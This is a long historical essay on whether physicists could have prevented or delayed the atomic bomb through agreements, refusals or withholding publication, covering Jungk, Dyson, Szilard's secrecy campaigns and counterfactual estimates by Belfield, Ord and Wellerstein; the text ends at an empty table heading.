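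Asilomar shows that scientists can organise a pause quickly, but that pause was a much smaller sacrifice than a ban on the bomb would have been. Most of the people who called for it wanted to do the research themselves, and the meeting produced guidelines that let the work resume. They were mainly worried about accidents, such as an altered organism escaping from a laboratory, and did not have to worry that a hostile government would win a war by ignoring the rules.

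In January 1939 nobody had yet measured whether fission releases neutrons, so the physicists in Washington would have had to renounce a weapon they had no firm reason to think possible. By the summer they had better reasons, but by then people in several countries had already written to their governments.

### Who the twelve would have been

Jungk and Dyson assume that very few people understood what fission might lead to, that these people knew one another well enough to reach an agreement, and that no government could build a bomb without them. If all three assumptions are correct, a few refusals would have been enough to prevent the bomb.

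Each assumption has some truth in it. Physicists were a small community, and their friendships had already survived one war. Jungk recounts that when Germany interned the British physicist James Chadwick during the First World War, his former German teachers helped him set up a laboratory in the camp. Dyson also had good grounds for saying that scientists, rather than political leaders, took the initiative in starting nuclear weapons programmes.

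But it is hard to say who the twelve were, and nobody in the summer of 1939 could have known whose silence would matter most. One could choose Fermi, Szilard and Wigner in America; Joliot-Curie and his collaborators Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski in Paris; Bohr in Copenhagen; Frisch and Peierls in Birmingham; and Heisenberg, Hahn and Harteck in Germany. That list includes nobody from the Soviet Union or Japan and no physicist born in America. It also omits Louis Turner, who pointed out in 1940 that a reactor could make plutonium. Frisch and Peierls are on it only with hindsight, since in June 1939 Peierls still thought that separating uranium-235 was impracticable.

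The more people an agreement needs, the less likely it is to hold. If twelve people each independently have a 95% chance of keeping their word, the chance that all of them do is 0.95¹², or about 54%. With fifty people it is about 8%. The percentages are invented, and a defector would still have had to persuade a government, but in some countries in 1939 that was not difficult. Walker's *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990) describes three separate approaches to the German authorities. Georg Joos at Göttingen sent the Ministry of Education a report on a lecture by his colleague Wilhelm Hanle about a possible reactor. Nikolaus Riehl, a physicist in industry, went to the Army Ordnance Office, and Harteck and Groth wrote to the army about explosives. Of these men, only Harteck is on the list of twelve above. Dyson was right that scientists took the initiative, but in Germany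 most of those who did were not famous, and an agreement among famous physicists would not have stopped them.

An agreement not to build bombs would also have had to deal with reactors. Joos and Hanle had proposed a "uranium machine", and participants at the first official meeting in Berlin, on 30 April 1939, discussed using fission to drive engines and did not mention a weapon. *Do bombs contribute to peace?*, the Times Higher Education review of *Ending War*, argues against Dyson that the demand for energy would have led to nuclear research anyway. A physicist could have promised in good faith not to make a bomb and then built a reactor, which would have brought a plutonium bomb much closer.

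### Refusing to do the work

Some physicists refused to work on the bomb. Patrick Marnham writes in the *Literary Review* that Max Born and Lise Meitner would have nothing to do with it, and Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, in late 1944, after he learned that there was no longer any danger of a German bomb. Isidor Rabi, a leading physicist at Columbia, turned down the post of associate director there because he thought radar mattered more to the war. None of these decisions stopped the project, which by then was enormous. Grygar (2023), in *Kontroverzní Jungkův bestseller Jasnější než tisíc sluncí a nacistický uranový výzkum*, gives a rough estimate of more than 200,000 people working on it directly.

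During the war, the Americans considered how much a bomb project depended on one physicist, and made plans to kidnap or assassinate Heisenberg. Peierls discussed these plans in The New York Review of Books in 1993, and cited the doubts of Philip Morrison, a physicist at Los Alamos. Morrison argued that by December 1944 any German project with a chance of success would have reached the stage of industrial problems, when individual scientists were no longer vital. By the same reasoning, physicists who refused to work on a bomb could do most to prevent it at the beginning, before a government had committed itself and while few people knew what to do.

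Even if a few physicists held back, others might propose the work. Peierls believed that Heisenberg and his colleagues never asked for a crash programme, because they thought a bomb was too distant to matter in the war. But a 150-page report to Army Ordnance strongly recommended building up the work on an industrial scale. Walker thinks the physicist Kurt Diebner and younger scientists probably wrote it. Army Ordnance decided against the proposal, but Heisenberg's restraint, whatever its motive, had not kept it from reaching the army.

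### What would have held an agreement together

An agreement made in the summer of 1939 would have had to survive the outbreak of war within weeks. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's younger colleague and close friend, later told Jungk that it had not been enough for physicists to be a family, and that perhaps they should have been an international order with power to discipline its members. But he doubted that modern science could have such an order.

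Physicists outside Germany also had reason to doubt even sincere promises from their German colleagues. In February 1939 the American physicist Percy Bridgman announced in *Science* that he would no longer admit scientists from totalitarian countries to his laboratory, because their governments could force them to do anything. Jungk found that surprisingly few people objected. Siegfried Flügge, a colleague of Hahn's, heard about the secret meeting in Berlin and thought it dangerous to hide such a development from the world, so he published a detailed article on chain reactions that summer. Even this openness made physicists in America suspicious, because they concluded that if the Nazis allowed so much to appear, they must know a great deal more.

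A little suspicion would have been enough to break the agreement. Suppose a refugee physicist in New York believed that Hitler having the only bomb would be a hundred times worse than America building one unnecessarily, and that an American bomb would remove the danger. Refusing to work on it would then make sense only if the chance of a secret German programme was below 1 in 100, and nobody in 1939 could have assured the physicist of that.

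Early in the war Peierls looked for signs of a German crash programme in the lists of physics lecturers that a German journal published every semester. Nearly all the lecturers were in their usual posts, teaching their usual subjects, which convinced him that there was no such programme. The Allied authorities still worried. According to the German physicist Klaus Gottstein, who is sympathetic to Heisenberg, physicists at Los Alamos felt or at least suspected that they were "in a race ...".

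Rotblat's own decision counts against Dyson's argument. The biographical account *Joseph Rotblat* explains that after Germany overran Poland, he chose to work on the bomb because he believed that only an Allied bomb could stop Hitler from using one. Dyson wished Rotblat had been in Washington, but if even Rotblat could not stay out of bomb work once the war began, it is hard to believe that a dozen other physicists would have.

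Heisenberg admitted to Jungk that America's prospects of building a bomb in 1941 were immeasurably better than Germany's, so an agreement by both sides to abstain would indirectly have favoured Hitler. A refugee could reject it for that reason without lacking moral imagination.

### Jungk's witnesses

Jungk's story of the twelve was part of a larger argument about blame. He wrote that the German physicists, who lived under a dictatorship, had followed their consciences and tried to prevent a bomb, while most of their colleagues in the democracies had put all their strength into building one. Walker concluded that Jungk's book did much to spread Heisenberg's claim of a conspiracy to deny Hitler the bomb. In a 1946 article, Heisenberg had implied that German physicists used their influence as experts to steer the work away from weapons. Walker found no support for this in the wartime documents,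 and thought it implausible that the physicists would have tried to prevent a bomb they believed nobody could finish before the war ended.

The story began soon after Hiroshima at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge where the British were holding ten German scientists and secretly recording their conversations. Weizsäcker suggested that they had not built a bomb because the physicists had not wanted to, on principle. Peierls noted that apart from this tentative remark, none of them gave moral objections as a reason. He also thought it unclear whether Heisenberg had made the moral claim to Jungk, though Heisenberg never publicly repudiated it.

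Jungk was open to such a story. Grygar describes him as a committed pacifist who relied heavily on interviews and letters from about a hundred scientists, and did not check what the Germans told him. The book infuriated several people who knew the events. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, said Jungk had attributed to him the opposite of what he had said. The physicist Edward Condon called the book thoroughly bad but so interesting that many people would read it. Max von Laue, who had been at Farm Hall, did not finish reading it.

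Jungk eventually agreed with much of this criticism. In his preface to the 1990 German edition of Walker's book, and again in his 1993 memoirs, he regretted having helped to spread a false legend. He wrote that he had respected the German physicists too much and had let his interviews with them, especially Weizsäcker, mislead him. He did not directly withdraw the remark about twelve people, which blames Heisenberg as much as Fermi. But his book is the only known source for the remark, and he later admitted that he had been too trusting of the people who told him such things.

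### Where a refusal could have worked

Heisenberg's reasoning about influence is still useful even if he did not act on it. When a weapon is possible but very expensive and a government is undecided, a few advisers can sway the decision through what they choose to tell officials. They have the most influence when they know something nobody else has worked out.

Frisch and Peierls were in this position in Birmingham in the spring of 1940. Peierls recalled that most scientists who might have considered a uranium-235 bomb would have guessed that it needed tons of the material, and at first nobody took the idea seriously. Frisch and Peierls estimated that it needed only a few kilograms. Their estimate led to the work of the MAUD Committee, whose report in July 1941 persuaded the British government to speed up its research. The Americans reorganised their project soon afterwards.

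Frisch and Peierls could have kept their calculation to themselves without a treaty, a conference or the consent of anyone in Paris or Berlin. Their silence in 1940 might well have delayed the bomb more than an agreement signed by twelve physicists in 1939. But Frisch's own reason for not staying silent was that some German scientists had probably had the same idea.

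## The view that the bomb was coming but its date and first owner were open

A third view, between Snow's and Jungk's, is that somebody would have built a bomb sooner or later, but the United States could easily have failed to build one by 1945. Its supporters disagree about how much people affected the date. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield, who studied existential risk at Cambridge, argued that the scientists who campaigned for the bomb and worked on it brought it forward "by perhaps a decade". Belfield wrote the essay as a warning to people who work on AI. Ord thinks that single individuals may have moved the date by up to a year or more. Wellerstein thinks that Einstein's letter to Roosevelt changed very little, but that British pressure in 1941 changed a great deal.

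| Author | What the author removes from history | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The scientists' campaigning and their work on the project | A bomb perhaps ten years later |
| Ord | One influential person | A shift of up to a year or more |
| Ord | British help | An American bomb during the war "very unlikely" |
| Wellerstein | The British push of 1941 | An American bomb by the summer of 1945 unlikely |
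| Wellerstein | Einstein | Almost no change |

All five claims could be true at once, because each is about the absence of something different. Even if the project could have survived the loss of any one supporter, it might have collapsed if it had lost them all.

### Where the estimates come from

Belfield calls a project a "sprint" if, at its peak, it takes something like 0.4% of a country's yearly output, as the Manhattan Project did. He thinks it reasonable to assume that the United States would not have sprinted unless many scientists had asked for it and volunteered. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all saw that a bomb would be hugely expensive and probably come too late to affect the war, and none sprinted. After the war the expense would have been harder to justify. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but Belfield thinks it caught up so quickly only because of its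 spies.

These are good reasons to expect a long delay, but they do not show how long. Belfield's figure of a decade is an informed guess, and other conclusions should not depend heavily on it. He says only that it is "plausible", and he does not estimate how fast a peacetime programme would have gone or how soon rivalry with the Soviet Union would have given Washington a new reason to pay for one. When a reader objected that his two main cases could not establish a general pattern, he replied that he had wanted to give people a memorable cautionary tale.

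Ord gives no calculation for his year either, but he gives examples. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's Uranium Committee, slowed the American work by filing away the British MAUD report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist at Birmingham, sped it up when he flew over to find out why nobody had replied. Ord also doubts that the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium, would have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. Comparing the national programmes, he notes that British and German physicists both mismeasured graphite and gave up on it as a moderator, although the measurement was not especially hard.

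Ord admits that his list is subjective and favours people whose actions were easy to observe or happened to matter. It also doesn't account for others who might have done the same things. If Oliphant had stayed in Birmingham, the British might have sent somebody else a few months later, and his effect on the date would have been those few months.

Wellerstein is wary of counterfactuals because he sees history as a chaotic system, in which nobody can change one variable and know the result. Still, he points out that Roosevelt had heard about fission before Einstein's letter reached him, and might have set up a committee anyway. The committee may not have been necessary, since by early 1941 it had failed to persuade the leading science administrators that a bomb was worth attempting. Wellerstein thinks that if they had remained unconvinced, there would probably have been no bomb in the summer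 of 1945.

Wellerstein makes his most sweeping judgement in an encyclopedia article, *The Manhattan Project*, where he calls the wartime bomb "an unexpected and improbable outcome". The project only just managed to produce three bombs by the summer of 1945, and with a few more months' delay it could easily have missed the war. The decision to go ahead also involved very few people. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, took the matter straight to Roosevelt, who apparently approved it without consulting anyone else. Wellerstein thinks a more ordinary procedure, with more officials involved, could easily have delayed or prevented the project.

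The historian Sabine Lee disagrees about Britain. In *Crucial?* (2022), she concludes that the United States would have had a bomb before Germany with or without British support. She does not think the British contribution was trivial, though. The British group at Los Alamos never had more than about 30 scientists, but almost a third of its long-term members led research groups.

Lee's conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because Germany decided against a full bomb programme in 1942, so the Americans could have finished years late and still beaten Germany to the bomb. Much of her evidence also concerns what British scientists did in America from 1943, whereas Wellerstein's claim is about the pressure they applied in 1941. General Groves called British help "helpful but not vital", but also wrote that without active British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.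 Ord finds these statements contradictory, but both could be true if the British contributed more by getting the project started and keeping politicians behind it than by their work in the laboratory.

The first owner was less open than the date. According to Lee, Churchill became the first national leader to approve a bomb programme, in the summer of 1941. That October Roosevelt suggested that the two countries might run the work jointly. Churchill took two months to send a cool reply, and when he proposed an equal partnership in June 1942, Roosevelt was no longer interested. Ord judges that wartime Britain lacked the industry to produce the material for a bomb on its own. In *Churchill's Bomb*, in the London Review of Books, the historian Steven Shapin imagined Britain going ahead with Canadian help and ending the war by bombing Berlin. Equal ownership by Britain and America was more realistic,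 and Churchill's slowness may have lost that chance.

### Why they can still disagree about "inevitable"

Belfield, Ord and Wellerstein give much the same account. The American programme achieved little before the autumn of 1941, the British helped to get it going, and no other country made a comparable effort during the war. But Belfield describes the bomb as having been brought forward, which suggests it was coming anyway, while Wellerstein's encyclopedia article, read alone, gives the impression that it was a fluke.

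The main reason is that Wellerstein and Snow are describing different events. Wellerstein calls the development of nuclear weapons during the Second World War an "improbable outcome". He does not say that it was improbable for any country ever to have them, so Snow could have accepted Wellerstein's claim without giving up his own view.

They also imagine different changes to history. The bomb would probably still have been ready in 1945 without Einstein, but this is very unlikely without the British programme, so anyone who considers only Einstein's absence will conclude that the bomb was hard to stop.

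There may be a real disagreement about what would have happened after 1945. Ord and Wellerstein say that without the British, an American bomb would probably not have been ready before the war ended, but neither says how late it would have been. Most people would call a bomb in 1947 inevitable for practical purposes. But if it had come in the late 1950s, after leaders had changed in both Washington and Moscow, calling it inevitable would leave out most of what matters.

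### Einstein's regret

In 1947 Einstein told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would not succeed in building a bomb. He expressed stronger regret to the chemist Linus Pauling, who visited him in November 1954, five months before Einstein's death, and wrote down what he said. According to the Israeli site Madan, Einstein called signing the letter the "one great mistake" of his life, but added that the danger of a German bomb had been some justification.

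This regret makes sense only if the letter mattered. Einstein was not consistent about whether it did. The American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project* quotes him as saying his part in the release of atomic energy was "quite indirect". If Wellerstein is right, Einstein blamed himself for something that would have happened anyway. The American government encouraged people to exaggerate his role. Wellerstein found that in 1945 officials slipped the letter into many early copies of their published report on the bomb. It was harder for anyone else to object if a famous pacifist had thought the bomb necessary.

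Einstein was also judging the letter with knowledge he could not have had in 1939. His words to *Newsweek* imply that he would have signed it again if he had still been in doubt about Germany. He described himself to the Japanese philosopher Seiei Shinohara as a convinced pacifist who still accepted force against an enemy "unconditionally bent on destroying me and my people", according to Popular Science's *Einstein's letter to Japan about atomic bomb fails to sell at auction*. Belfield uses Einstein's regret to support his case, but agrees that the scientists were arguably right given what they knew.

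Some commenters on Belfield's essay thought Einstein had regretted the wrong thing. One argued that the tragedy was the decision to carry on after the German programme had ended, not the letter. Another suggested that Einstein could have been wrong to regret the letter, as he perhaps was to remove the cosmological constant, a term he had added to his equations of gravity. If America had not taken the lead, this commenter wrote, the Soviet Union might have built the bomb first and used it to conquer an empire.

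### What a delay might have gained

Even a short delay could have kept atomic bombs off Japanese cities. The order of 25 July 1945, quoted in Restricted Data's *Were there alternatives to the atomic bombings?* (2015), directed the air force to drop the first bomb as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and any others as soon as they were ready. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. If Japan had still surrendered in 1945, a bomb ready the following spring would have come too late to be used in the war.

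Belfield thinks this would have made the arms race less intense, because people would not have believed that the bomb had won the war in Asia. Szilard and the 69 other scientists who signed his petition in July 1945 similarly feared that if rival powers had such weapons without any control, every city would be in danger of sudden annihilation.

More time might also have helped the people who wanted international control. Bohr had proposed making the Soviet Union a partner before the bomb was finished. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill blocked the proposal. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, shows that Bohr had sympathisers close to Churchill. A wartime agreement required Britain's consent before America used the bomb. Sir John Anderson, who oversaw the British project, and Churchill's scientific adviser Lord Cherwell both worried about using it without diplomatic preparation.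 Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went to the American Secretary of War on his own initiative and suggested giving the Japanese 48 hours' warning.

Churchill kept these doubts from spreading. When Anderson asked him to tell more ministers about the bomb, he wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin. Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister less than two weeks before Hiroshima, had known "absolutely nothing" about the bomb. A six-month delay would have given Attlee's government time to form a view, but it would not have removed the other obstacles Belfield mentions, which were American indifference to control and Stalin's distrust of everyone.

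Belfield's most hopeful conjecture is that the bomb might have arrived after Stalin's death on 5 March 1953, when agreement on control might have been easier. That would have required a delay of more than seven and a half years, so the conjecture depends almost entirely on his estimate of a decade's delay being roughly right. The Soviet programme would also have had to be equally late. Ord's cases support a delay of only a year or two, which would have put the first bomb in 1946 or 1947, with Stalin in power and relations with the West getting worse.

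Matthew Yglesias describes a different benefit in Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project*. He thinks that if reactors had begun as a peaceful technology, they would have come later but more people would have accepted them. Britain's Calder Hall, which opened in 1956 as the world's first nuclear power station, mainly made plutonium for weapons, and the most common type of modern reactor was originally a submarine engine. But Yglesias imagines a world without Hitler or the war. Both would still have existed if physicists had kept quiet about fission, so their silence might not have brought this benefit.

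### What a delay might have cost

Several commenters on Belfield's essay thought he was judging with hindsight. One asked what would have happened if the scientists' worst fears about Germany had been correct, and argued that, given their uncertainty, they had to consider the possibility that a murderous regime would have the only bomb. Another thought better control of weapons later was not worth a greater risk of Nazi, Soviet or Japanese dominance, and asked how anyone could have argued for delay during a total war. Belfield answered that no one would have needed to, because the other powers never started a sprint for the bomb and it took a great deal of effort to get the Americans to start theirs.

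We now know that an American delay would have done little to help Germany, which surrendered more than two months before the first American test and was far from having a bomb. Ord considers the threat serious even in hindsight, because Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the Manhattan Project. Popp, de Klerk and Reed conclude in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's technical and economic reach. That would have left plutonium, which is made in a reactor, and the Germans never got one to run.

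A long delay makes a Soviet monopoly a more plausible danger, but the Soviet programme depended on the American one. Ord notes that Soviet physicists learned about plutonium from spies in 1943, and that until then they had wrongly believed a reactor needed enriched uranium. Without the Manhattan Project, they would have had no American work to copy. The danger would have been greater if the Americans had started and then progressed slowly, because spies could still have passed on their research.

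If the bomb had come too late for the war, it might also have made a later war worse. Genealogies of Modernity's *Hiroshima and Nuclear Counterfactuals* (2021) argues that we should compare the bombings with realistic alternatives, some of which look worse. Shortly after the war, officials expected to make 10 to 12 plutonium bombs a year. At that rate, if the United States had finished its first bomb in early 1946, it could have had about fifty by 1951, and no leader would have seen what one did to a city. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb more than a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

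The claim that the memory of Hiroshima has restrained anyone is a conjecture that cannot be tested. The danger of losing that restraint is also greatest if the delay is short. A ten-year delay to the whole technology would probably have held back the stockpiles and the hydrogen bomb too, but a six-month delay would have prevented little besides the bombing of Hiroshima.

The most immediate consequence would have been a longer war against Japan. American commanders planned to invade Kyushu in November 1945 and Honshu the following March. One commenter on Belfield's essay predicted that invasion and starvation would have destroyed Japan as a nation. Another replied that this assumes the bombs caused the surrender, which is plausible but uncertain. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the air force's official history, says no answer to the question of whether they did will satisfy everyone.

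The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August, between the two bombings. Engelsberg Ideas' *The invasion of Japan that never was* treats this as mattering as much in Tokyo as the bomb did, and HistoryNet suggests that the Soviet attack on Manchuria might have been enough to force a surrender. If Japan had fought on, the Americans were ready to bomb the railways that carried its food, which could have caused a famine. Conventional bombing, which had already killed about 400,000 Japanese civilians, roughly 100,000 of them in one raid on Tokyo in March 1945, would also have continued. Delaying the bomb long enough to spare Hiroshima would therefore have risked more deaths from famine and bombing, but delaying it further once the war was over would not have added to that risk.

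## Could the physicists have kept the secret?

Physicists twice tried to keep fission research out of the journals. Leo Szilard began the first attempt from New York in February 1939, but it failed in April. The second began a year later, only in the United States, and largely succeeded. These attempts are the best evidence on whether withholding publication could have stopped anyone from building a bomb.

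### The campaign of early 1939

Szilard had wanted something like this since 1935, when he had the idea of a chain reaction but knew of no element that would sustain one. Weart describes a letter in which Szilard proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that physicists should share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and because he had patented it, they suspected him of wanting money.

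The news of fission gave Szilard a new reason to seek secrecy. He heard it from Wigner at Princeton in January 1939, then spent a week or more in bed with a fever. By the time he recovered, Fermi had also thought of the chain reaction and talked about it in Washington. In taped reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled asking Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi to keep quiet. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

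On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments", but he did not ask Joliot to hold anything back. He explained that he was writing only so that Joliot would understand a cable he might send in a few weeks if the Americans decided to restrict publication. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and Joliot's colleague Lew Kowarski recalled that the Paris group assumed Szilard had given up the idea.

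Meanwhile, Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn saw neutrons coming from uranium as it split, and Fermi's group soon found them too. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Teller met Fermi in Washington and argued for holding the papers back. Fermi thought open publication was basic to scientific morality, but said this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority.

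Before they left Washington, they learned that the Paris group had already published a note in *Nature*, on 18 March, reporting that fission releases neutrons. Fermi concluded that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because the note did not give the number of neutrons released per fission, and a chain reaction depends on that number. He also thought Joliot would agree to withhold results if Columbia kept withholding its own, since the Americans would be reading French results while the French saw none of theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

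Szilard had probably missed his best chance by then. He had his own evidence of neutrons on 3 March and had told Joliot to expect a cable, but nothing went to Paris until 31 March. A cable in the first days of March might have reached Joliot before his first paper came out.

### Why Paris refused

On 31 March, Victor Weisskopf cabled Hans von Halban, a close friend in Joliot's group, with a plan he had drafted with Szilard. Physicists would send their papers to the journals as usual, so they could later prove who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Meanwhile, manuscripts would go to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

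Almost everyone else they approached agreed. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support, and *Nature* and the Royal Society seemed likely to cooperate. The group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to hold back its future papers. John Tate also joined. He edited the *Physical Review*, which handled nearly all the important physics papers in the United States. Bohr doubted that a bomb was feasible or that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to delay publication.

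The French replied around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had just learned of a 24 February report by Science Service, an American news agency, that Richard Roberts at the Carnegie Institution had seen neutrons from uranium. These were delayed neutrons, which come out some seconds after a fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. In March the agency had added to the confusion by describing the French discovery as a confirmation of Roberts's. Szilard cabled back that Roberts's result was harmless and that his group had promised to cooperate. Joliot answered: "Question studied my opinion is to publish now".

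He wrote in a letter of 19 April that he had certainly been one of the first to understand Szilard's reasons, and that he accepted the principle of an agreement. But other people were also working on the question, and journals and newspapers in France and abroad had already explained what fission might mean for energy. He thought an agreement would be effective only if it covered every laboratory that might take up the subject.

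Joliot called these his only reasons. His colleagues later remembered others, which Weart collected. If the group kept quiet and somebody else published, it would lose the credit and might then have trouble raising money to develop nuclear power, which it thought much closer than a bomb. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that came, as far as they knew, from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. These memories date from long afterwards but are plausible, because Fermi had written to Paris as a competitor and had not mentioned a pact. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of 1945, traces the refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*, sent in before all the Americans had joined. This was presumably Roberts's letter.

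Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish too, partly because of another misunderstanding. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist at the University of Illinois, knew about the Columbia experiments, and concluded that the results had already spread. In fact, Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, who had promised to keep the results secret.

Weart thinks the campaign came very close to succeeding. The confusion over Roberts and Goldhaber supports him, since a small change in events would have cleared up either mistake. Joliot's condition was a more serious obstacle. He wanted an agreement that covered every laboratory able to do the work, but Szilard's purpose was to exclude the German ones.

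### What the April paper set off

On 7 April the Paris group sent *Nature* an estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission, and the journal printed it on 22 April. The estimate was between three and four, usually quoted as 3.5. The Columbia groups had estimated about two, and the true average is about 2.5.

The difference mattered to anyone deciding whether to take a bomb seriously. To keep a chain reaction going, half the neutrons must split another nucleus if each fission releases two, but fewer than three in ten must if each releases 3.5. The French figure was too high, so it made a chain reaction look easier than it was.

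In Germany, the letters from Joos and from Harteck and Groth followed within days. The Ministry of Education asked Abraham Esau, the president of the national bureau of standards, to organise a conference, which met before the end of April. Badash and colleagues report that the participants decided to obtain all the uranium in the country, and that Esau banned the export of uranium compounds. By the summer, Army Ordnance had its own office for nuclear research under Kurt Diebner. When war began, Germany was the only great power with a military office that worked only on fission.

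The British reacted just as quickly. George Thomson at Imperial College London and Lawrence Bragg at Cambridge thought the paper very important. On 26 April the minister responsible for coordinating defence asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain as much Belgian uranium as they could. The Belgian mining company had little in stock, but its president agreed to tell the British if anyone else showed unusual interest. Thomson and Mark Oliphant began experiments, Thomson in London and Oliphant in Birmingham.

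The Soviet case is less clear. The physicist Igor Tamm is said to have told a group of students that the French discovery meant a bomb could destroy a city to a radius of perhaps ten kilometres. At about the same time Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet project, and some colleagues wrote to the Academy of Sciences about uranium. Weart says only that the French work may have prompted them to write.

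The April paper largely explains why the German and British governments took up fission that week, but it explains much less of what they did later. In Britain, the early interest had nearly died out by the end of 1939, and Frisch and Peierls's calculation revived it the following spring.

### If Joliot had agreed

Even if Joliot had cabled his consent and the Paris and Columbia teams had both withheld their April papers, any physicist who read *Nature* would still have known from the March note that fission releases neutrons, and the obvious next step was to count them.

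Reporters had not joined the pact either. On 11 February *Science News Letter* connected fission with explosives, apparently for the first time in print, though only to tell readers to discount talk of blowing the world to bits. But the headline of the Science Service story of 24 February raised the possibility of an explosive chain reaction, and the story quoted Fermi as saying that the possibility of a chain reaction certainly existed.

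The private manuscripts could also have leaked. Bohr, Fermi and the French all doubted that copies could pass among laboratories in four countries without reaching Germany or the Soviet Union.

Independent measurement would probably have been slower than the physicists expected. Experimenters had to distinguish the few neutrons released by fission from the many that had caused it, which took ingenuity and a powerful source of radioactivity. The French and Fermi imagined rivals everywhere, but Weart found only one group besides the French doing a similar experiment, the one at Columbia, although Luis Alvarez at Berkeley had also begun to look. In the Nuclear Museum's *Spencer Weart's Interview* (2018), Weart said the French replied to Szilard that everybody would know pretty soon anyway. He added that physicists everywhere took about a week to confirm the energy of fission, but some months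 to show that neutrons could multiply.

Siegfried Flügge worked in Berlin, outside any agreement, so he would still have been free to write his article of June 1939. In it he reviewed fission research from around the world and calculated that in a large enough mass all the available uranium would react in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Without the April papers he would have had no good figure for the number of neutrons, but he could have assumed one and given the same warning.

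The groups in Paris and at Columbia took about two months from the news of fission to detect the neutrons, and a few more weeks to estimate their number. A German group that took up the problem after the March note might have needed until the summer or autumn to do the same. If nothing leaked, Joliot's agreement might have delayed official German interest by three to six months. That is a guess, and one newspaper story or stray manuscript could have cut the delay to a few weeks. After September, scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission because of the war.

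A pact would have done little to slow the Americans or the British directly, since they would have gone on reading each other's manuscripts, but it could have slowed them indirectly. By April 1940 the American Uranium Committee had heard that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium, and Smyth lists this report as one of two important new factors at the committee's meeting that month. If German work had started later, the Americans might have felt less urgency.

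### The second attempt

In July 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that physicists might still establish "a sort of second line of defense". He was right about the questions, since the findings on graphite, plutonium and the critical mass of uranium-235 were still to come.

Szilard began with his own work. In February 1940 he finished a long paper on how a reactor of uranium and graphite could sustain a chain reaction, and sent it to the *Physical Review* with a request not to print it yet. He also used the paper to put pressure on the government. Einstein wrote a letter, which was passed on to the White House, saying that the paper would appear unless somebody held it up. This led to another meeting of the Uranium Committee on 27 April, but when Szilard raised secrecy there, an admiral suggested that the physicists could censor themselves.

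Szilard knew that secrecy would be hardest on young physicists, who needed publications to build their reputations. He had suggested to the committee's chairman that a special fund might pay them extra. No fund appeared, but he still persuaded Herbert Anderson, Fermi's graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis already in proof.

That spring Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's absorption of neutrons and found it extremely low. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd, but Pegram, who had decided in favor of publishing a year earlier, took Szilard's side, and Fermi kept the result secret.

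At the end of May, Louis Turner sent Szilard his paper on how a reactor could make plutonium. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, and let Turner think there was an official effort to withhold such work. There was no such effort yet, but Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing his paper.

Nobody had warned Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley against publishing, and they had not connected their work with fission. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed their letter on neptunium, the element formed as uranium-238 turns into plutonium. Physicists as far away as Britain protested its publication.

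Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had recently joined a division of the National Research Council. To prevent more lapses, he persuaded it to set up a committee on publications. Smyth dates his proposal to April 1940 and Weart to about the beginning of June. Editors sent papers that might be sensitive to Breit, who shared them with a small group and told the editors which to hold back. He promised the authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates. Ernest Lawrence wrote to him that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier, but now felt the country was essentially "on a war basis". After the war, the *Physical Review* printed many of the withheld papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium (APS News, 2024).

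The plan had no legal force, and the government did not help run it. It succeeded where the first attempt had failed partly because France was falling, which made the danger obvious, and partly because far fewer people had to agree. Physicists in France, Britain and Germany had already stopped publishing, so an American who kept quiet was less likely to lose credit to a foreign rival, and Breit's promise about dates addressed the remaining worry.

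### What the censorship kept from other countries

Ord traced when each national programme reached the main ideas, so it is possible to check how much the Americans gained by their silence.

| Finding | What the Americans did in 1940 | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
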